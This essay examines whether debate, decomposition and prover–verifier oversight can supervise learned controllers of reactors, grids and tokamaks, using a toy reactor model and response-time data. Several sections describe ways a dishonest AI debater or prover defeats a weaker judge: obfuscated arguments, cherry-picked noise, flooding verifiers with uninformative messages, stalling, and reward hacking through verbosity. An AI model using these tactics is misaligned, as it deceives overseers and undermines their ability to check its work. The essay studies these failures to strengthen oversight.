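# Debate and other scalable oversight methods for continuous physical control

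## Physical controllers and the oversight methods built for text

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker judge supervise a system more capable than itself at the task. AI safety research has concentrated on a few of these methods, including debate, decomposition and prover–verifier methods. Their inventors mostly had question-answering systems in mind, and later experiments mostly used reading passages, mathematics problems, computer code and general knowledge. AI systems can also run machinery, where their output is a stream of numbers, such as a valve position, a generator's power or the current in a magnet.

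Suppose a learned controller has run the cooling of a chemical reactor for a year, using less energy and keeping temperatures steadier than the shift operators ever did. It then moves the cooling valve from 60 per cent open to 35 per cent, although the operators would have left it alone. The controller may have learned a regularity in the plant that they have never noticed, or the new setting may be wrong. They cannot tell which from the setting alone, and the controller's record is little help if the plant has drifted into a condition that did not occur during that year. If they overrule the controller whenever they disagree with it, they lose the advantage they installed it for, but if they never overrule it, they are not overseeing it.

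### The feedback loop and its controllers

Control engineers describe this situation as a feedback loop. The plant has a state, the quantities that determine how it will behave next (temperatures, pressures, concentrations). Sensors measure part of the state, with some error and delay. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns these measurements into a control action, the number or vector sent to the actuators at one time step. The action changes the state, and so do disturbances, the influences that the controller does not choose, such as a warmer feed or a jump in demand. Then the sensors measure again. A bad action therefore changes the conditions for the next action, unlike a wrong sentence in a report, which stays on the page until somebody corrects it.

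The oldest kind of controller, the simple feedback loop, compares a measurement with a target and acts in proportion to the gap, often with extra terms for how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. The whole rule fits on one line that an engineer can read.

Model predictive control requires more computation at each step. The program uses a mathematical model of the plant to search for the sequence of future actions with the lowest predicted cost within stated limits. It applies only the first action, then repeats the search at the next step with fresh measurements. Its choices can surprise an operator, but the model, the cost function and the predicted path are all available to inspect.

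Oversight is hardest for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which gives an overseer less to inspect. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network over a very large number of trials, usually in a simulator, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The finished network maps measurements directly to actions. It need not produce a forecast, and nobody has written down a reason for any particular output.

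A small example plant makes the differences concrete. It is an illustration and describes no real reactor. The reaction runs faster when hot, so the reactor heats itself. Let x be the deviation of its temperature from the target. Once a second the deviation changes according to

x(next) = 1.05x − 0.5u + w

where u is the cooling action, between −1 and 1, and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The action counts from the normal rate of cooling, so a negative u means less cooling than usual. The safe set, the states that the plant must never leave, is |x| ≤ 2. Left at normal cooling, any deviation grows by 5 per cent a second.

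A simple feedback loop for this reactor could be u = x, clipped to the valve's limits. For deviations up to 1, this gives x(next) = 0.55x + w, so without disturbances the deviation shrinks by 45% each second, and disturbances alone can never hold it above about 0.22. A model predictive controller could choose ten actions for the next ten seconds that minimise the sum of squared deviations plus a penalty for using cooling water. A learned policy could be trained with the negative of this total as its reward.

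Suppose the learned policy chooses u = 0.2 at x = 1, where the simple loop would cool at full power. The next deviation will lie between 0.85 and 1.05, well inside the safe set, so the action is not dangerous in itself. Whether it is wise depends on things the equation leaves out. The policy may have access to an upstream measurement that usually changes before the feed gets colder, in which case full cooling would waste water and overshoot. The policy may also be wrong. With one state and one action, an engineer could plot the whole policy as a curve and argue about its shape, but a judge would need help with a plant that has several hundred measurements, because no such plot exists.

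### Debate

Debate supplies the help in the form of an opponent. In the version of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems play the following game in front of a human judge:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, under an instruction such as rewarding whoever said the most useful true thing.
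5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two chess masters is evidence about an opening move.

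Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to defend every part of it, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw and can choose where to look. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, questioned whether it holds outside domains where people can easily check the facts.

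The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with computational complexity. A judge limited to quick computations (polynomial time) who checks a single proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, even if they take an enormous amount of time. The debaters do this by repeatedly halving the computation in dispute. One debater, Alice, states the outcome of a long computation and its state at the midpoint. If she is lying, at least one half contains the lie. The other debater, Bob, names that half, and Alice gives a new midpoint. After ten rounds, a dispute over 1,024 steps has narrowed to a single step, which the judge can check.

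Running a plant model forward is exactly such a computation, which makes the argument look promising for control. It has a catch that Irving and colleagues point out themselves: the protocol works only when the simulation has no randomness. If each step includes noise, a liar can choose the noise so that every single step is plausible and the end result is next to impossible. In the example reactor, a debater who sets w to 0.1 fifteen times in a row takes the plant from x = 0 out of the safe set at normal cooling, and no individual step breaks the rules. (Later proof protocols cover some random systems.)

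"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first experiment that replaced language with images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and 48.2 per cent of the time from four. In the debate, both players saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher. Accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

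The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so they stood in for nearly perfect debaters. The liar also had to commit to one false digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar instead, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4 per cent. Neither side could fake a pixel, so the judge, though weak, received only real evidence. The equivalent in a plant would be sensors that nobody can tamper with.

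Results with language are less striking. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain. Accuracy started below 50 per cent partly because the study recruited about half the judges from people with a wrong belief about the topic, and 57.6 per cent is still a poor score on a question with two options. When weaker language models judged, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

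*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the spread. On code and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's statements instead of summarising them as testimony. Debate had no effect when the critic lacked this advantage. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This last finding is promising for machinery because one critique takes less computation and time than a debate, but it comes from tasks where a program can verify the answer.

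### Decomposition

Decomposition means splitting a question too hard to judge into smaller ones that can each be judged. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, the best-known training method built on decomposition. A human expert breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current AI system, and combines the replies into an answer. The system is then trained to produce that answer directly. At first its replies are useless and the human does all the work. Once it can answer simple questions, the human and several copies can together answer slightly harder ones, and those answers become the next training targets.

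The method requires that a person coordinating several copies do better than a single copy alone, even if only slightly. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it by comparing two designs for a public transit system. The human asks separately about usefulness, cost and risks, then splits each of these further, for instance dividing cost into construction and maintenance. Waiting to see which design works better would take about ten years per data point, so the human relies on this decomposition instead.

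Their experiments are much more modest than the example. They used five toy problems, and a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. In one of the problems, which bears directly on control, the system receives a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item ends up after k applications of the table. This is the same task as predicting the state of a noise-free machine with 64 states after k steps. The solution is again halving, so the system goes 2k steps by going k steps and then k more. It learned this and the other four tasks from tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

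Decomposition and debate are closely related, and Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification. The practical difference is that a human (or a model imitating one) picks the subquestions in amplification, while in debate they are picked by an opponent with a strong incentive to find the weak spot. This matters when there are many options. A debate can in principle find the best of a thousand valve positions in two moves: Alice names one, Bob names a better one if it exists, and the judge compares the two. Amplification has to work through a tree of comparisons to find the same position.

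### Prover–verifier methods

In a prover–verifier method, a strong, untrusted system (the prover) supplies an answer along with evidence that a weak, trusted checker (the verifier) can test with little computation or judgement. The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which requires the verifier to be complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always get it to say yes when the correct answer is yes, and sound if no prover can get it to say yes when the correct answer is no.

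*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned these requirements into a training game between two neural networks. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says yes, even if that answer is wrong. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The networks developed their own protocol, in which the prover sent coordinates and the verifier looked at that spot. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

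The order of play matters a great deal. Anil and colleagues analysed eight ways to arrange the game and found that sound and complete protocols are equilibria in only three. In all three, the verifier fixes its checking rule before it sees the case, and the prover never commits first. A prover that commits first does best by sending uninformative messages, a failure they call "flood-the-zone". For a plant, this means engineers should settle what counts as adequate evidence before anyone trains a controller to supply it.

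Later work on language models loosened the definition. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) requires the checker to withstand deceptive provers only from the same model family as the honest one. This is easier to achieve but gives no assurance if someone swaps in a stronger model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between a fixed solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which puts the solution into checkable form without changing the answer. This might suit a plant owner, who could keep the best-performing controller unchanged while a second system produced the evidence.

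In the example reactor, some claims are trivial to check in this way. One line of arithmetic shows that u = 0.2 at x = 1 keeps the next state safe, whoever proposed the action. Claims about all future steps need a certificate, a function whose easily checked properties imply that the plant stays safe. The claim that 0.2 is better than 0.8 has no short proof unless someone first defines "better" and specifies what the feed will do.

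### Obfuscated arguments

Debate and decomposition share a weakness that appeared in experiments with people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which human debaters argued over physics problems before human judges. They fixed several faults in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

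Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite, though nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to locate a factor, which nobody can do. Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would fool anyone in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worry more about the physics arguments, in which the dishonest debater repeatedly asserts subclaims that sound natural, would help the false answer, and each have about an even chance of being true. After enough rounds, the debater has several useful false premises, and the result looks like a long but honest argument.

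Honest arguments get long. Two that were written out had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to reach the right verdict, because small doubts compound over many steps. Thirty independent steps that are each 99 per cent likely are all correct 74 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent each, the figure falls to 29 per cent, and no human judge can reliably tell 96 per cent from 99 per cent.

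A debater could easily defend a control action with an argument like this: "Cooling at 0.2 is right because the catalyst is ageing, the upstream sensor reads slightly high, the feed will be colder in four minutes and the downstream column can absorb the difference." Each clause is reasonable, and a rival debater may be unable to test any of them on the spot, but one false clause is enough to invalidate the recommendation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments small enough for someone to find the flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that eases the problem for robust arguments.

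### What the methods assume

All of these methods start from a question that has an answer, such as "Does this image contain a plus sign?" The question "Is 0.2 the right cooling action?" has an answer only after somebody has decided how heavily to penalize water use and a hot reactor, and over what period to add up the penalties. Even then, the answer depends on disturbances that have not happened yet. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin is never revealed. The next value of the disturbance w is likewise unknown during the debate, so a debate can at most settle which action was the better bet.

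Claims must also break into smaller claims, with an agreed way to combine the results. Irving and colleagues are comfortable when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. Costs in a transit plan roughly add up, but effects in an industrial plant often don't, because cooling one vessel changes the pressure in the next, and two actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

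The judge at the bottom of the tree must be competent to assess the smallest claim. For text, that claim may be a line in a document that any reader can look up. For the reactor, it may be a statement about the temperature one second from now, and a good model of the plant is far more useful for checking that than a person's intuition. A judge with a consistent weakness is worse than a noisy one, because a model trained against it will learn to exploit the weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic against a fixed, weaker AI judge on mathematics problems. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

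Finally, the procedure needs time to finish. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could return to the same question repeatedly and keep the debate from reaching a point the judge could settle, until they deducted part of the debaters' score for each further round. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who shows that a question is too hard to resolve within the limit. "We do not know" is an acceptable outcome in a conversation, but it has no equivalent in a reactor, because leaving the valve at its normal setting is also an action and lets the deviation grow.

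The original proposal partly avoids this difficulty. For systems that act on the world, such as robots, Irving and colleagues call for one debate per action during training and none afterwards, so each debate could take any amount of time. They add that debate is not meant to solve robustness, the problem of a system behaving badly in conditions unlike its training, which is what the operators in front of the valve were worried about. If the operators want a debate on the live decision, time is limited. Under the rules of Carro and colleagues, a debate can be up to 600 words long. A judge reading 250 words a minute needs almost two and a half minutes to read a debate of that length, during which the example reactor receives 144 control actions.

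## How much time each layer of control leaves for oversight

Those 144 actions are a problem only if the judge has to approve each one before the valve moves. Distinguishing between the sampling period, the delay and the deadline helps show when that is necessary.

The sampling period is the time between one control action and the next, one second in the example reactor. The delay is the time from a measurement until the action based on it takes effect, including any checking in between. The deadline is the latest time at which a decision can safely take effect, after any check on it. Engineers choose the sampling period when they design the controller. The deadline depends on how fast the plant drifts, how close it already is to a limit, and how strongly the actuators can counter the drift.

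### The deadline in the example reactor

Suppose the reactor is at x = 1 and the valve stays at its normal setting (u = 0) while a judge considers what to do. In the worst case the disturbance w is 0.1 every second. Adding 2 to both sides of the reactor's equation gives x(next) + 2 = 1.05(x + 2), so after n seconds

x(n) = 3 × 1.05ⁿ − 2

The value is 1.83 after five seconds and 2.02 after six, which is outside the safe set. Starting full cooling at second five still keeps the next value below 1.53, so the judge has five seconds, enough time for a person to read about 20 words. If the same equation described a plant with one-millisecond steps, the judge would have five milliseconds.

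The deadline changes with the state, while the sampling period stays at one second. At x = 0, the judge has 14 seconds. At x = 1.5 it has two seconds, and at x = 1.9 the cooling has to start immediately.

A weaker actuator makes the deadline earlier. Suppose full cooling lowered the deviation by only 0.15 per second, instead of 0.5. Against the worst disturbance, it could barely hold the reactor at x = 1 and could not bring the temperature back from anything higher. A judge who took one second would miss the deadline, even though the temperature would not cross the limit for another 39 seconds. Operators who watched only the distance to the limit would therefore overestimate how much time they had.

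The safety deadline also depends on what the valve does while the judge decides. If it followed the simple loop u = x, the deviation would shrink and there would be no deadline. The plant would lose only what the better action would have gained.

Sensors and actuators also take part of the time. If the thermometer lags by one second and the valve needs two seconds to move, the judge has two of the five seconds left. Published response times usually leave out these delays. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), for example, measures GPT-6 Astra's response time in robot control from the end of its latest observation request to the start of its next action, including any read-only tool calls in between.

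A verdict can also arrive in time but be out of date. Suppose the learned policy proposes u = 0.2 at x = 1. The judge's approval is correct for x = 1, but it arrives five seconds later, when x has reached 1.83. Holding u = 0.2 for one second from there is still safe, but holding it for two can take the deviation to 2.02.

Simulated robot tasks show a similar pattern. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) added delays to a fast decision method. Robots completed about 88 per cent of tasks when decisions took one to five times as long as they originally did. Completion fell to 52 per cent at ten times and 28 per cent at twenty times, because the scene changed faster than the decisions arrived.

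The same work simulated a language model sharing a processor with the motor controller. The controller missed 74 per cent of its deadlines because the processor could not interrupt the model's long computations. Faster memory reduced this only to 72 per cent. An AI judge sharing the controller's processor could therefore cause the kind of failure it is supposed to prevent, unless the controller can interrupt it.

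### The layers of a plant and a grid

Large installations divide their decisions among layers that run at very different speeds. The times below are rough customary values, and individual installations can lie well outside them. In a process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, the layers are typically these:

| Layer | What it decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Whether to trip a pump or shut down a reactor | Milliseconds to seconds |
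| Regulatory loops | Valve positions that hold each flow, pressure and temperature at its setpoint | 0.1 to 10 seconds |
| Supervisory predictive control | Setpoints for many loops together | 30 seconds to several minutes |
| Economic optimization | The most profitable operating point | Hours |
| Scheduling | What to make and when | Days to weeks |

An electricity grid has a similar arrangement:

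| Layer | What it decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Whether to disconnect a faulty line or generator | Tens of milliseconds to about a second |
| Inertia and primary response | Inertia involves no decision: spinning machines slow down and give up energy. Generators and batteries then adjust their power to the frequency | Immediate to 30 seconds |
| Secondary control | Changes in power that restore the frequency and the planned flows between areas | 30 seconds to 15 minutes |
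| Dispatch | The output of each generator | 5 minutes to an hour |
| Day-ahead commitment | Which power stations will run | About a day |

A person who needs a few minutes to read a debate could judge schedules, commitments and most dispatch decisions. Supervisory control is borderline, and the regulatory loops and the protection layer act too fast for this kind of review.

### How fast language models respond

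An AI judge reads faster than a person. Most available measurements are of language models acting as controllers, but a judge would also need at least one similar model call.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) used language models to set the power of two small laboratory heaters. One agent proposed the settings, and others checked them and sent bad ones back for revision. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) timed a model that adjusts the rules for scheduling computing tasks from autonomous vehicles. *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compared a small language model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on driving decisions near pedestrians. *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) measured how long Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, took to produce flight commands before and after special training.

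| Source | Task and system | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Heater power, real equipment | Mean 34.2 s, range 10.6 to 72.7 s |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Heater power, digital twin | Mean 12.5 s, range 5.1 to 93.0 s |
| *When Do LLM Agents Help?* | Scheduling rules | Mean 3.0 s, 95th percentile 4.3 s |
| *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* | Flight commands, original model | 1.65 to 2.49 s, depending on the task |
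| *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* | Flight commands, specially trained model | 0.095 to 0.144 s |
| *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* | Driving decisions, small language model | Up to 1.26 s |
| *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* | Driving decisions, reinforcement learning policy | 0.00124 to 0.00145 s |

These figures come from different hardware and tasks, and the heater study used models that are now several generations old, so they can't be read as a ranking. They do give the order of magnitude. At three seconds a call, one critique followed by one verdict takes six seconds, but the reactor allows only five from x = 1. A full debate takes longer. In the flight study, response time rose with prompt length, so the judge's call also slows down as the transcript grows.

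A deadline should also be compared with the slowest response time, not the average. The heater agents on the digital twin took 12.5 seconds on average to respond, but once took 93 seconds. An engineer who relies on a judge has to allow time for its slowest answer or decide in advance what the plant does when an answer is late.

On the real heaters, the temperatures kept changing while the agents deliberated, so new readings no longer matched their predictions. This led to more rounds of revision and longer delays. Vyas and Mercangöz then moved to the digital twin, which they could pause for 30 seconds at each decision. In both settings, the language model still controlled less accurately than a conventional feedback loop. On the twin, GPT-3.5 came closest, with an average error about three times that of the conventional loop.

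A slow enough plant avoids most of this time pressure. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) tried predictive control, reinforcement learning and GPT-4o on a miniature greenhouse, recording its temperature once a minute. Predictive control had the smallest average error, but the sensor was accurate only to half a degree, so they were reluctant to call any of the three superior. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) puts one class of control loops in mobile networks at 10 milliseconds to one second, and the response time of a large language model at 200 milliseconds to several seconds. It recommends leaving the fast decisions to simple policies and using language models for plans that last seconds or minutes.

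### Timescale separation

This recommendation follows an old principle of control engineering. The slow layer does not choose valve positions. It chooses a setpoint r, and a fast loop holds the temperature there. In the example reactor the fast loop could be

u = 0.1r + (x − r)

The first term is the cooling needed to stay at r, and the second corrects any deviation from it. Putting this into the reactor's equation gives, for the gap e = x − r,

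e(next) = 0.55e + w

Without disturbances, the gap between the temperature and the setpoint r shrinks to 5 per cent of its original size within five seconds of a setpoint change. Disturbances can add at most about 0.22 to the gap, as with the simple loop u = x. A supervisor that changes r once a minute can therefore ignore the details of the fast loop and treat the temperature as equal to r, to within about 0.22. This is called timescale separation, and a common rule of thumb is to make each layer five to ten times slower than the one below it.

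This works only if the slow layer respects three limits. The setpoint r must leave room for the gap. If r stays between −1.5 and 1.5, the temperature stays within 1.73 of its target. The setpoint must also not jump too far, because the formula for the gap holds only while the valve can deliver the action the loop commands. If each change is at most 0.5, the cooling action never exceeds 0.88, which is below the valve's limit of 1. The supervisor must also wait for the gap to close before changing r again.

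Under these limits, no permitted setpoint can take the reactor out of the safe set, so the judge has a minute to decide only whether the setpoint is a good one. Approving r = 0.8 also limits the actions that follow, which the judge doesn't see. Once the reactor has settled there, every action until the next decision lies between about −0.14 and 0.30.

All of this depends on the fast loop following its formula. If a learned policy replaces that loop, approving a setpoint gives no evidence that the policy will hold it. Someone has to prove that the policy stays within the band, or an automatic gate has to keep it there.

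*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) states the principle in a general form for systems in which a language model resets the parameters of a fast controller. The model chooses new values every few seconds or minutes, using measurements as old as its response time, and the parameters stay fixed in between. The result requires the fast loop to be input-to-state stable, which means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations and that the deviations die out if the disturbances stop. If the model's errors are also bounded, so is the deviation of the whole system. The bound grows with the size of the errors and the time between choices.

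The result assumes that the model's errors are bounded. A simple program can enforce a bound by clipping every setpoint to a permitted range, like the ±1.5 in the reactor. This guarantees that a bad setpoint does limited damage, but one inside the range can still waste energy until it is changed.

The slow layer also needs a rule for what to do when an answer is late. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* keeps the language model out of individual scheduling decisions and falls back on the last approved parameters or a simple default. The reactor could similarly keep its old setpoint, which is reasonable for a minute but less so if the feed has changed since.

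### One policy in place of several layers

When control layers run on different timescales, a judge can evaluate the setpoint that the slower layer passes to the faster one. Some learned policies remove this setpoint. The best-known example controls a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields to study nuclear fusion. Conventional tokamak control estimates the plasma's shape and position from magnetic measurements, and separate loops then correct the position, current and shape. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network that turns the measurements directly into commands for the magnets about 10,000 times a second.

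At that rate, a language model that takes three seconds to answer is 30,000 actions behind. Judging only some of the actions does not help much, because instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). That paper develops a similar controller for DIII-D, an American tokamak. The controller's policy works from raw magnetic signals, without the intermediate estimate of the plasma's shape. Engineers can still compute that estimate, but checking it would not check the policy, because the policy's actions do not depend on it.

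There are good reasons to build controllers this way. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) improved on the work of Degrave and colleagues, with up to 65 per cent better shape accuracy in simulation and training for new tasks at least three times as fast. Experiments on the Swiss tokamak TCV supported the simulation results. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the plasma's vertical position, which conventional designs control with a separate loop. A policy that controls only vertical position can leave the slower decisions about current and shape to layers that people can review.

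Even a policy that handles all of the control receives its targets, such as the desired plasma shape and current, from outside. People can debate those targets before a discharge and study the recordings afterwards. They can't oversee the policy during the discharge, which lasts only seconds on machines like these.

### Inverters and the Iberian blackout

Electricity grids are losing some of the time between their layers of control. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls their response within milliseconds. Inverters normally add no spinning mass to slow a change in frequency.

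In a standard approximation, when a grid loses a fraction p of its power, its frequency initially falls at 50p/(2H) hertz per second. Here 50 is the normal frequency, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply full power. If H = 5, a loss of 5 per cent lowers the frequency by 0.25 hertz per second, so without any response it takes four seconds to fall from 50 to 49 hertz. If H = 2, the same fall takes 1.6 seconds.

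Inverters can also invalidate the assumption that the fast layer has settled. About half an hour before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the grid oscillated at 0.63 hertz for several minutes, which investigators traced to converters in southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The same investigation warned that a European grid with more inverters and fewer conventional generators could develop new oscillations between regions that die out slowly, according to Enlit, an energy trade publication.

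The blackout began with rising voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the investigation organised by Europe's transmission operators, found no single cause and does not list AI among the factors. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected around Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts followed almost at once. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first trip, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

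The generators had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but strongly affects voltage. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to trip. Operators could counter this with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they switched them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. They had no time to reconnect those reactors. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

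Some of the rise in voltage came from setpoints that changed too fast. Many Spanish solar and wind plants had to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when they suddenly cut output, they also absorbed less reactive power. ENTSO-E found that where the rate of change was not limited, the effect was sometimes comparable to switching a large piece of equipment. Power Magazine attributes fast ramps partly to changes in market schedules, so a slow commercial layer was sending the fast layer sudden jumps that timescale separation rules out.

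The speed of the operators' earlier decisions is harder to fault. The operators had minutes to deal with the oscillations and followed an established procedure, cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. A debate over whether the measures would damp the oscillations would have reached the right answer but missed the danger, unless a debater had brought up voltage.

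The automatic defences acted quickly and disconnected customers as designed, but they could not stop the cascade. Their design assumed a shortage of generation and a falling frequency, whereas high voltage drove this cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia from spinning machines. The panel recommends automatic switching of the shunt reactors and smoother changes in generator output. Automatic switching would remove a decision from people who cannot make it in time, and smoother output would make the grid more predictable for the people in the slower layers.

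## Debating a single control decision

Setpoints and dispatch schedules leave minutes or hours for a debate. Having enough time does not make the debate useful, though. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A debate takes longer than the deadline allows.
2. A control action seldom has a right answer, because nearby values do almost equally well.
3. The merit of an action depends on all the actions that follow it.
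4. The judge cannot assess even the smallest claims in the debate.

The sceptic concludes that debate cannot be used to judge control actions. Any one of these premises would be a serious obstacle if true, so a defender of debate must answer each of them.

### The deadline

Debate is too slow to settle each action in a fast control loop before the valve moves. Debaters can still argue about a setpoint for the next minute, a plan for tomorrow, or an action in yesterday's log. A verdict on yesterday's action can't change that action, but it can expose a fault in the policy or serve as a training signal.

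### Nearly equal actions

Suppose the example reactor is at x = 1 with no disturbances, and the cost of an action is the square of the next deviation plus half the square of the action. The lowest cost is 0.735, at u = 0.7. At 0.6 and 0.8 the cost is 0.7425, only 1 per cent higher. A debate over whether 0.7 or 0.8 is right would therefore be about a difference smaller than the error of many sensors.

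The best reply is to change the question, so that Alice claims only that her action's cost is at most 5 per cent higher than that of any alternative. To refute her, Bob has to name an alternative whose cost hers exceeds by more than 5 per cent. Every action between 0.48 and 0.92 then passes. The action 0.2 fails, because Bob can name 0.7 and show that the cost of 0.2 is about 26 per cent higher. Borderline cases remain, but a wrong verdict on one does little harm, since an action just outside the range has almost the same cost as one just inside it.

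Some questions about safety have definite answers that simple arithmetic can find without a debate. At x = 1.9, the worst disturbance takes the next deviation to 1.995 if u = 0.2 and to 2.005 if u = 0.18, so only u = 0.2 is certain to keep the reactor in the safe set.

### Later actions

The best action is 0.7 when the cost covers only one second. Suppose instead that the cost includes every later second until the temperature settles, and that the simple loop u = x takes over after the first action. The best first action is then 1, the valve's limit, and choosing 0.7 raises the total cost by 13 per cent.

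Whether an action is dangerous can also depend on later actions. Choosing u = 0.2 at x = 1 takes the deviation to 0.95. If the simple loop then takes over, the deviation falls below 0.1 within another four seconds. If the valve stays at its normal setting, the reactor leaves the safe set 16 seconds later, even without disturbances.

The total cost of a control action depends on the actions and disturbances that follow it, so debaters can argue about each action together with a named rule for all later actions and a forecast of the disturbances. Each candidate action then has one predicted trajectory and one total cost, which a computer can calculate. A good control loop also limits how far ahead debaters need to look. Under the rule u = x, the effect of choosing one first action over another shrinks by 45 per cent each second, so less than 0.3 per cent of it remains after ten seconds. Batteries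 and reservoirs need a longer horizon, because energy or water used now is unavailable hours later.

### The smallest claims

Experiments with text debates give the sceptic's last premise some support. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often a weaker AI system succeeds in overseeing a stronger one. It measures general capability by Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in a direct contest. At a 400-point gap, it estimates that debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who guesses at random.

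In the underlying experiments, two language models argued opposite sides of a question over three rounds. A third model judged the transcript without seeing any source text. The experiments used 20 questions from each of four text datasets, and none involved machinery. Engels and colleagues calculated the 51.7 per cent from lines they fitted to the results. The figure is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models they tested were only 274 points apart. The experiments ran in early 2025, mostly with models released in 2024. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

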